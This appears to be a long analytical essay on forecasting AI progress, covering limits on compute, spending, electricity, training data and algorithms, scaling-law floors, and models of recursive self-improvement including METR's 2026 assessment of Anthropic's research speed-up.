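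The costs of other products fell much further. Sichel cites estimates by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of light fell about 3,400-fold between 1800 and 1992, and that of computing at least two trillion-fold between 1850 and the early 2000s. The amount a dollar buys doubled a little over three times for nails, almost twelve times for light and about 41 times for computing. There is therefore no single historical figure for how many S-curves a field can stack, and a forecast for AI depends largely on whether the forecaster models it on nails or computers.

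A Hacker News commenter argues that new S-curves are close to unpredictable, because anyone who knew the details of a major innovation would already have made it. This is a good argument against predicting what the next method will be or when it will arrive, but a weaker one against forecasting how often new methods arrive. Insurers, for example, can predict how many houses will burn in a year without knowing which ones. But a rate estimated from half a dozen AI landmarks is very uncertain, and it can change when people's reasons for seeking new methods change.

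The reasons a technology will not get a successor are sometimes visible in advance. Alexander suggests that a good engineer could have worked out the limits of the last generation of aircraft engines, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next. Nails fell from about 0.4% of American GDP in 1810 to less than 0.01% by 2017, so halving their price again would save the country very little. Better AI is still worth a great deal to the companies that build it, so they have a strong incentive to keep looking for a successor to current methods, but they may not find one before those methods reach their limits.

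## Estimating headroom from what drives progress

AI developers improve their models with more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and they need money for all of it. Forecasters don't need test scores to estimate how far some of these inputs can grow. This method avoids the main weakness of curve fitting, but it gives a limit on an input, so forecasters still have to work out how that limit would affect the models' ability.

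### From a limit to a date

As with the bacterial colony, an input at $x$ with a limit of $L$ has $\log_2(L/x)$ doublings left. Often the limit is growing too. If the input multiplies by $g$ each year and the limit by $h$, they meet after

$$t = \frac{\ln(L/x)}{\ln(g/h)}\ \text{years}$$

For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their combined use could double about twice before they used all of it. Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's grows threefold. A dollar also buys 49% more chip performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the two companies' computing power grows between 4.5-fold and sixfold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year.

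If xAI grows at a similar rate, the formula implies that the three companies would be using every AI chip in the world 1.4 to 2.7 years after the middle of 2025, or between the end of 2026 and early 2028. Google, Meta and many smaller firms need chips as well, so the three companies' growth has to slow before then.

### Computing power and money

The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Most of this growth comes from spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chips improve by 49% a year, which together give 5.2-fold growth. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would double training compute every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

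Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that growth in computing power at the top companies would depend more directly on total chip production once they held a much larger share of it, and that speeding up production would require "dramatic economic changes" because investment in AI was already close to $1 trillion a year. A Bank of America forecast has data centre spending rising from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026). Spending would then grow 45% a year, and computing power about 2.2-fold a year after allowing for better chips. The nearest limit on computing power would therefore slow its growth from about fivefold a year to between twofold and threefold.

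Training runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that they have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year and could reach a full year around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Runs much longer than a year make little sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, run length would double a little more than once before reaching that limit. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

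The size of the largest data centre is a softer limit, because developers can spread one training run over several sites. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and is now equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless another site passes it, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months. Data centre growth is easier to forecast than test scores because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so most of the big sites that will open by the end of 2028 are already under construction or will be soon.

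Nobody knows the most that a company or a country would pay for one training run. In a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI tentatively capped the cost at between 0.014% and 1.5% of world output (an 80% interval). World output was then about $117 trillion, which puts the cap between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion. In that model, the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year from there, the largest run will cost about $5 billion at the end of 2026 and reach the cap between the end of 2027 and late 2031. Because costs grow so fast, a hundredfold uncertainty about the cap leads to less than four years of uncertainty about the date.

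The model doesn't let spending hit the cap abruptly. If $v$ is what spending would be without a cap and $l$ is the cap, actual spending is

$$l\left(1 - e^{-v/l}\right)$$

At first, actual spending is almost equal to $v$. When $v$ reaches the cap, actual spending is 63% of the cap and growing much more slowly. The result is an S-curve whose ceiling comes from an economic judgement instead of a fit.

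### Electricity

In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level (summarised in Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That scenario shows where existing policies would lead, so the projected doubling is not an upper limit.

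The world has much more electricity than that. According to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, the IEA forecasts total consumption of 33,600 terawatt-hours in 2030, of which data centres would use about 3%. The difficulty is getting power to particular places quickly enough. According to the outlook, grids and equipment supplies could come under strain. The outlook includes 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, roughly Great Britain's peak demand, as Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. If they ran constantly at full capacity, those sites alone would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, most of the increase the IEA expects from all data centres.

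The growth of AI computing power depends as much on chips' energy efficiency as on the supply of electricity. In April 2026 the IEA forecast that AI's electricity demand would triple by 2030, according to w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). If AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2030, it will rise almost a hundredfold. Doing that with three times the electricity would require chips to double the work they do per kilowatt-hour every year, much faster than the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar (although the two need not move together). So either AI's electricity use will exceed the IEA's forecast or the growth of computing power will slow. It is quite possible that electricity use will exceed the forecast, because use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve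 rapidly*, and five years at that rate would multiply it more than sevenfold.

### Training data

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Longterm Wiki, an online reference, credits Epoch AI with an estimate that the stock of high-quality text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives a date inside that range. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers get the most from their computing power by increasing model size and training data together, at about 20 tokens per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. For a budget of $C$ operations, the best amount of data is therefore

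$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of when it made its list. If all of that had gone into pretraining at the recommended ratio, it would have used 41 trillion tokens, which leaves just under three doublings. Because data grows with the square root of computing power, a fivefold yearly rise in computing power means a 2.2-fold rise in data. At that rate the text runs out in early 2028.

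This limit applies to human-written text. Developers can train on the same text more than once or generate new text with a model. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, which trains models on their own attempts, so running out of text would restrict pretraining more than AI progress as a whole.

The table lists the limits that have an estimated date.

| Input | Recent growth per year | Nearest limit | Doublings left | Date reached |
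|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading companies' share of AI computing power | about 2× | all AI chips | about 2 from 2025 | end of 2026 to early 2028 |
| Length of a training run | 1.4× | one year | about 1 | around 2029 |
| Cost of the largest run | 3.5× | 0.014–1.5% of world output | 2 to 8 | end of 2027 to late 2031 |
| High-quality text | about 2.2× | 300 trillion tokens | about 3 from 2025 | 2026 to 2032 |

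Several of these limits fall before 2030, but their effect on ability may be modest. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less computing power, so forecasters often multiply the gains from algorithms and computing power to get growth in "effective compute". Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that better algorithms were worth a 2.5-fold increase in computing power each year in image recognition. If language models have improved at a similar rate, effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year and doubles every 3.3 months. METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so each doubling of effective compute has recently coincided with almost one doubling of task length. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year and that relation held, the horizon would double about every five months, which is still faster than METR's original seven-month trend.

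The relation may well not hold. Training compute was already growing fivefold a year when the horizon doubled every seven months, so something else must have changed. Slower growth in computing power could also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

### The error that no model can remove

Scaling laws are a rare case in which the formula for progress contains an explicit limit. They predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted

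$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. It is above zero because nobody can predict with certainty what a writer will put next. Their estimate of $E$ was 1.69, which means that even a perfect predictor would face, on average, as much uncertainty as a choice among 5.4 equally likely tokens.

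The loss approaches $E$ ever more slowly. With exponents of $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$, halving both removable terms takes about eight times as many parameters and twelve times as much data, or roughly 90 times the computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, that takes almost three years.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and refitted the same formula. They put $E$ at about 1.82 and concluded that the original confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the refit reduces the estimated headroom by more than a third, from 0.25 of removable loss to 0.16. Forecasters rarely have better conditions for estimating a limit than these, with hundreds of controlled experiments and a formula that fits well.

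Even an exact value of $E$ would not set a ceiling on useful ability, because loss averages over every token and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in 10,000 decides whether a proof works, and a model raises the probability it gives to the correct token from 1% to 90%. The model used to fail almost always and now usually succeeds, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00045, about 1/300 of the disagreement over $E$.

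A model at the floor would also be very capable. To predict the next line of a correct proof as well as anyone could, it would have to be able to work out much of the mathematics. In 2023, Epoch AI used this idea to estimate how much computing power AI would need to do scientific work. The less removable loss a model has, the more of its text a judge must read to tell it from an expert's. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power it would take before the judge had to read as much text as a scientific paper contains. It treats the answer as a soft upper bound, since some ways to automate reasoning may take less computing power than imitating people's writing. Reinforcement learning may be one. It can reward correct answers that no person has written down, so a floor on the error in predicting human text does not limit what it can teach.

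### How much better algorithms could add

The limit on algorithms is the least certain. Epoch AI polled its own staff about it for its 2023 model, and the resulting distribution has a median of about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and an 80% interval from about two to twelve. At the 2.5-fold yearly rate from image recognition, that interval leaves between under six and 30 years of progress.

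The research organisation Forethought reached a higher figure in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). Its central estimate for software is about twelve orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings, roughly the top of Epoch AI's range. The estimate begins with the human brain, which performs about $10^{24}$ operations while a person grows up and learns. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then still in the future, would need $10^{29}$ operations, each about as useful as one in the brain. Matching the brain's efficiency would then save five orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden (2025) add another four to ten for improvements on the brain itself, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, evolution searches blindly, and biology restricts what a brain can be like. The total is nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve.

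Both parts of the sum are weak. The first five orders of magnitude depend on a guess about one model's training. With Grok 4's $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations instead of $10^{29}$, the gap to the brain would be 2.7 orders. But if a model is less capable than a person at many things, its gap is larger than the difference in operation counts. The other four to ten orders are mostly informed guesses about gains that nobody has demonstrated. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and expresses limited confidence in its methods. The estimate still gives a reason to doubt that algorithmic improvements are almost exhausted, since the brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible.

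Forethought also estimated how far hardware could go.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | $10^{12}$ ($10^{9}$ to $10^{15}$) | 40 (30 to 50) |
| Better chips of the present kind | 200 times | 8 |
| Better chips of any conventional kind | about $10^{6}$ | 20 |
| More chips, powered by sunlight reaching the Earth | 300,000 times | 18 |

The figure for conventional chips comes from Landauer's limit, a law of physics that sets the least energy needed to erase one bit. A joule is enough for at most $3 \times 10^{20}$ erasures. Forethought assumes ten erasures per operation, which gives $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule, compared with about $10^{13}$ for chips in 2025. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle perform more operations per joule. The figure for more chips assumes that AI's share of electricity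 can rise a hundredfold and that solar power can multiply the energy supply 3,000-fold.

These physical limits leave plenty of headroom, but they are almost no help in forecasting the next decade. Forethought deliberately set aside human constraints such as regulation, and it notes that diminishing returns could slow progress long before physical limits do. Money and grid connections become scarce after a few doublings, while Landauer's limit is about twenty doublings away. The software estimate matters more for near-term forecasts because developers can improve algorithms without building anything physical, and AI itself may do much of that research.

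### Human experts as a supposed ceiling

Language models learn largely from what people have written, so it may seem natural that they would level off at about the ability of the best human experts. The game of Go is evidence against treating that level as a general ceiling. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind rated that version at 3,739 points. In October 2017 it published AlphaGo Zero, rated at 5,185, which had learned only by playing against itself. In the Elo system, the weaker side's expected score is

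$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\Delta/400}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in rating. For a difference of 1,446 points, that is about one game in 4,000. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against the version that had beaten Lee.

Go is a favourable case because it has exact rules, and a program can play millions of games that each have a clear winner. Mathematics is closer to what language models do. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-produced disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the mathematician Gil Kalai discussed in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). The conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Specialists had worked on it for decades without settling it, but a system trained heavily on human mathematics found a disproof, which the proof checker Lean confirmed.

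Both examples come from fields where a computer can check the result, which gives an AI system something better than human examples to learn from. Human level could remain the limit for longer where the only training signal is human approval, as in much work that calls for judgment. A system can't easily learn to make better decisions than its judges would if the judges can't recognise those decisions as better.

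Some tasks do have low ceilings, but for reasons unrelated to people. Weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring today's conditions grow roughly exponentially. If the error starts at $\varepsilon_0$, doubles every $\tau$ days and makes a forecast useless when it reaches $\varepsilon_1$, the forecast is useful for

$$\tau \log_2\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_0}\ \text{days}$$

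If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring the atmosphere twice as precisely extends the forecast by only two days, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely extends it by 20. The gains are smaller in the real atmosphere because small disturbances grow faster than large ones, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. No amount of intelligence can remove that limit. An AI system could have dozens of doublings left in mathematics and almost none in predicting whether it will rain on a particular day next month. Because the limit depends on the task, forecasters need to consider each task separately.

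### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued for this approach in the essay *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He accepts that extending a trend is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but tasks it can't do at all have no trend to extend. For those tasks, forecasters tend to imagine a slightly better version of current AI, which Erdil thinks makes them badly underestimate progress.

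The essay gives several examples. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level AI the field had covered in 20 years, and extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He assumed that language models could affect 20% of tasks and that automation would be cost-effective for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Erdil considers this reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but not for systems that can do tasks current models cannot.

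Erdil instead starts from the brain as proof of what is possible. The brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, or about $10^{24}$ by the age of 30. AI developers can already match both figures, and on most tasks they have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with a search of at most $10^{45}$ operations, and Erdil infers from the size of the genome that the algorithm is much smaller than 100 megabytes.

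The essay uses this to estimate the chance of finding the right algorithm by 2030. AI developers had spent between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ operations in total by 2025, and Erdil expected that to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the current total and $10^{45}$, three more orders out of 15 give a 20% chance. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

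The 20% depends heavily on an upper limit that comes from thermodynamics and is probably far too high. If the search could take at most $10^{38}$ operations, the same calculation would give 38%, and with $10^{35}$ it would give 60%. The estimate also depends on the thousandfold increase. If cumulative computing power grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would rise about a hundredfold in five years, and the 20% would fall to 13%. The calculation also spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, which is only a way of expressing ignorance.

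Estimates of the brain's computing power are also rough. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast, which Erdil cites as a famous use of the same method, put the figure ten times higher. The essay's examples also favour Erdil's side, since it lists failed extrapolations but no failed forecasts from first principles. METR's seven-month trend was about two doublings too low by late 2026, which fits Erdil's claim about the direction of the error, but the brain comparison gave no figure for 2026.

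Erdil's reasoning did better at predicting which tasks AI would be able to do first. Frequently cited work on automation had treated a need for scientific skill as a sign that a job would be hard to automate with language models. Erdil expected the opposite, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement but very little time to make people good at science. The mathematical results of 2026 support this. The best models still fail at some work, such as designing a useful evaluation. Forecasters have no series of scores to extend for such work, so they may only be able to base an estimate on the task's difficulty.

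## When AI speeds up AI research

How quickly developers use up the headroom in algorithms depends partly on who does the research, and AI now does a growing share of it. That research produces better AI, which then does more of the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, a term that covers everything from AI giving human researchers modest help to AI doing all the work.

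Anthropic began publishing figures on AI's role in its own research in September 2026, with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

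Anthropic's models were grading their own contribution. The share of tasks that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much faster research goes, because the remaining tasks may be the slow ones. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The share of AI-led tasks cannot exceed 100%, but if it reached that ceiling, a forecaster could not infer from it how much further AI could improve.

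### The feedback equation

The standard model of the loop comes from the economics of growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lets $A$ stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power supplies. Research raises it at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is its productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ reflects how much extra labour helps, which is less than proportionally if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ reflects how fast new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, then $L = CA$, where $C$ is the computing power devoted to it. With $C$ fixed, the equation becomes

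$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

The relative growth rate is therefore $cA^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, this rate rises with $A$, because the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If $\lambda$ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last, but growth never stops, so diminishing returns of this kind cannot produce a ceiling by themselves.

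For illustration, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Chan and colleagues' central estimates of $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, a ratio of 1.39, and cites a 90% interval for the ratio of 0.73 to 2.09. The table shows what these values imply if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and $\beta$ stays at 1.01.

| Ratio $\lambda/\beta$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings | After that |
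|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 21% longer | 34 months | slower and slower |
| 1 | same length | 22.5 months | steady exponential |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 14 months | infinite after 19 months |
| 2.09 | 54% shorter | 8 months | infinite after 8.4 months |

The interval includes both a loop that fades and one that runs away. Li and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the logarithm of the ratio, which gave a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. The central $\lambda$ is also above 1, the maximum in Ord's version of the theory. Nobody in this debate expects $A$ to become infinite. If the equation gives an infinite value at some date, it must have stopped describing the world by then.

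### Where the ceiling enters

Li and colleagues recall a 1960 forecast by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The trend ended within about a decade of the forecast, when population growth began to slow, and the date passed uneventfully.

Ord adds a limit to the feedback equation with a damping term like the logistic curve's. With a ceiling of $K$, one version is

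$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

The damping is negligible while $A$ is far below the ceiling $K$, so whether growth accelerates at the start depends on $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and hardly on $K$, which determines where the acceleration ends.

The height of the ceiling has little influence on the date the loop reaches it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the loop with a ratio of 1.39 follows the undamped equation until it hits its ceiling and then stops. It reaches 100 times its starting level after 15.9 months and 10,000 times after 18.5 months. With steady doublings every 4.5 months, those two levels would be 30 months apart. For an accelerating loop like this one, a hundredfold error in the ceiling shifts the end date by less than three months but changes the system's final ability a hundredfold.

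Headroom also limits how fast growth can get. With three doublings left, the same loop would reach at most 2.25 times its original growth rate. With 40, Forethought's central estimate for software, the growth rate would rise about 50,000-fold and $A$ would double every four minutes. No developer could design, train and deploy a new model in that time, so something else would slow growth long before software reached its limit.

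An intelligence explosion could stop at any of several levels, and different explosions could stop at different ones. The limits Ord lists range from those of intelligence itself (even an ideal reasoner could not predict a chaotic system far ahead) to those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. An explosion could also stall early because of flaws in the AI system that started it. Even unlimited efficiency would not make a system better at everything. Ord points out that efficiency could keep rising while performance plateaued on work that a program cannot check.

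### The time each cycle takes

The feedback equation models improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, gains arrive in steps, because researchers have to design, train and deploy a better system before it can help them. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity.

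If every cycle takes at least a month, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be far faster than exponential without reaching infinity on a finite date. It can reach infinity on a finite date only if cycle times shrink towards zero quickly enough. In a toy model from 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers, and therefore their own speed, in each cycle. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

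Ord thinks it very unlikely that real cycles could shrink like that. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but the gains from doing so would probably run out soon if the model stayed the same.

If each cycle has a minimum length and yields a fixed percentage gain, the explosion has four phases. Growth is first exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over and cycles get shorter. Once cycles reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a faster rate. Finally, it slows along a logistic curve as the system nears its ceiling. A forecaster who correctly measured the acceleration in the second phase could still be badly wrong to extrapolate it.

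The fixed percentage gain matters because a minimum delay doesn't stop acceleration if each cycle adds more than the last. Li and colleagues added a three-month delay to the loop with a ratio of 1.39. $A$ no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would become a millionfold improvement about half a year later, if the system had that much headroom.

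### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside measurement of the loop so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. For eleven weeks from August 12, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

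The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own figures show, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Mowshowitz notes that a reader with data only from public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Data from unreleased models rules out that reading, but outsiders do not have that data.

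METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, AI adds about 0.7 to the original pace of 1, and other factors add about 0.2. Using the all-developer figure, AI would add only about 0.3. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life".

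Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR reports that Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR's willingness to disclose these limits makes its judgment more credible, but the 80% figure still depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

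Anthropic's statements show that wording can change how large a speed-up sounds. In August its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Some outside forecasters had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

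### How much a doubled pace implies

As Cotra explains, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms, and only algorithmic progress has accelerated. If each used to supply half of the growth, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing power grows as before, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much effective labour.

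Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, though both numbers are very rough. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The same arithmetic can also support a more cautious conclusion, since ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress.

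Whether the acceleration compounds depends on every part of the loop. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages and asks how much METR's findings should change a forecaster's view of each.

In the first stage, more capable AI provides more research labour. Davidson thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in ECI accompanied a large rise in useful labour. OpenAI's figures also suggest a strong effect. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurement that by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, though they caution that running time is not the same as effective labour.

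At the second stage, the extra labour has to increase total research effort even though computing power for experiments grows no faster than before. Davidson has seen economists endorse a strong bottleneck view, in which the scarcer input sets the pace of progress, so faster labour alone should make little difference. A doubled pace contradicts that view but is consistent with the one he always found more plausible, that computing power becomes the bottleneck somewhat later, so he revised his view of this stage only slightly.

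The third stage runs from research effort back to better AI. Davidson is a little more optimistic about returns to research because some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, as when reinforcement learning started to work well. There is a trade-off between his first and third stages, because a reader who doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration has to explain it another way, most obviously by higher returns to research effort.

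Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he used to, but he thinks an intelligence explosion is only moderately more likely and "could go either way". He thinks the AI Futures Project is more confident that one will happen. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast, which he thinks society could not handle.

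### The case for bottlenecks

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published five weeks before METR's report, argues that the feedback loop from AI to AI research is far too weak to cause runaway progress. Naam estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He argues that large figures for AI's contribution to research translate into much smaller gains in actual progress, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed merely to keep progress from slowing.

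If Naam's "strength" corresponds to the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, he estimates it at between 0.1 and 0.2, far below the bottom of the interval that Li and colleagues cite. If computing power stays fixed and the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, then at a ratio of 0.2 the second would take about eight months, the third 14 months and the fourth two years. As long as developers keep buying more chips, AI can go on improving quickly even with a weak feedback loop, and Naam expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

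METR's findings count against Naam's view that there are no signs of runaway acceleration, but less than they might seem to. Part of his case rests on data from OpenAI, whereas METR studied Anthropic. A single doubling of the pace is also compatible with a weak loop. For example, a large one-off gain in research labour could raise growth for a while before harder problems brought it back down. To show that the loop sustains itself, METR would have to find the pace still rising, or at least holding steady, without an extra boost from computing power. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

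James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, gives a more specific reason why computing power could hold back automated researchers. He argues in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a discussion with Davidson, that some of the most valuable algorithms, including the transformer, show their benefits only at large scale. Millions of AI researchers running small experiments could therefore miss or reject such methods. If he is right, the pace of discovery depends partly on how fast the largest training runs grow, and a feedback loop confined to software would fade sooner.

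Tillman and Davidson also discuss how far such a loop could go. One estimate of how much more efficient than the brain AI could become extends the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. Tillman doubts the estimate because it implies an ideal learner with a brain the size of a honeybee's that studies for a million years. This is a reasonable objection to extending the law so far beyond its data, and accepting it would lower the estimated limit without affecting whether acceleration starts. Davidson thinks an explosion would not be stopped by a lack of training data, or by AI that works well in the laboratory but poorly outside it, though both are possible obstacles.

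The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen. He doubts that the question matters much in practice, since he expects AI to look "godlike" by 2040 either way. The dispute matters more to anyone who has to prepare within a few years, because the two sides disagree mainly about how much warning there would be.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

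We cannot tell from a measured speed-up whether an explosion has begun. Ord shows that growth towards infinity depends on returns at every level of ability, however high, so high returns over the range measured so far are only limited evidence. Suppose monthly growth in some measure of ability rises from 10% to 20% and then 30%. If that pattern continues, ability grows much faster than exponentially but does not reach infinity in finite time. Whether growth looks faster than exponential also depends on the scale used to measure ability.

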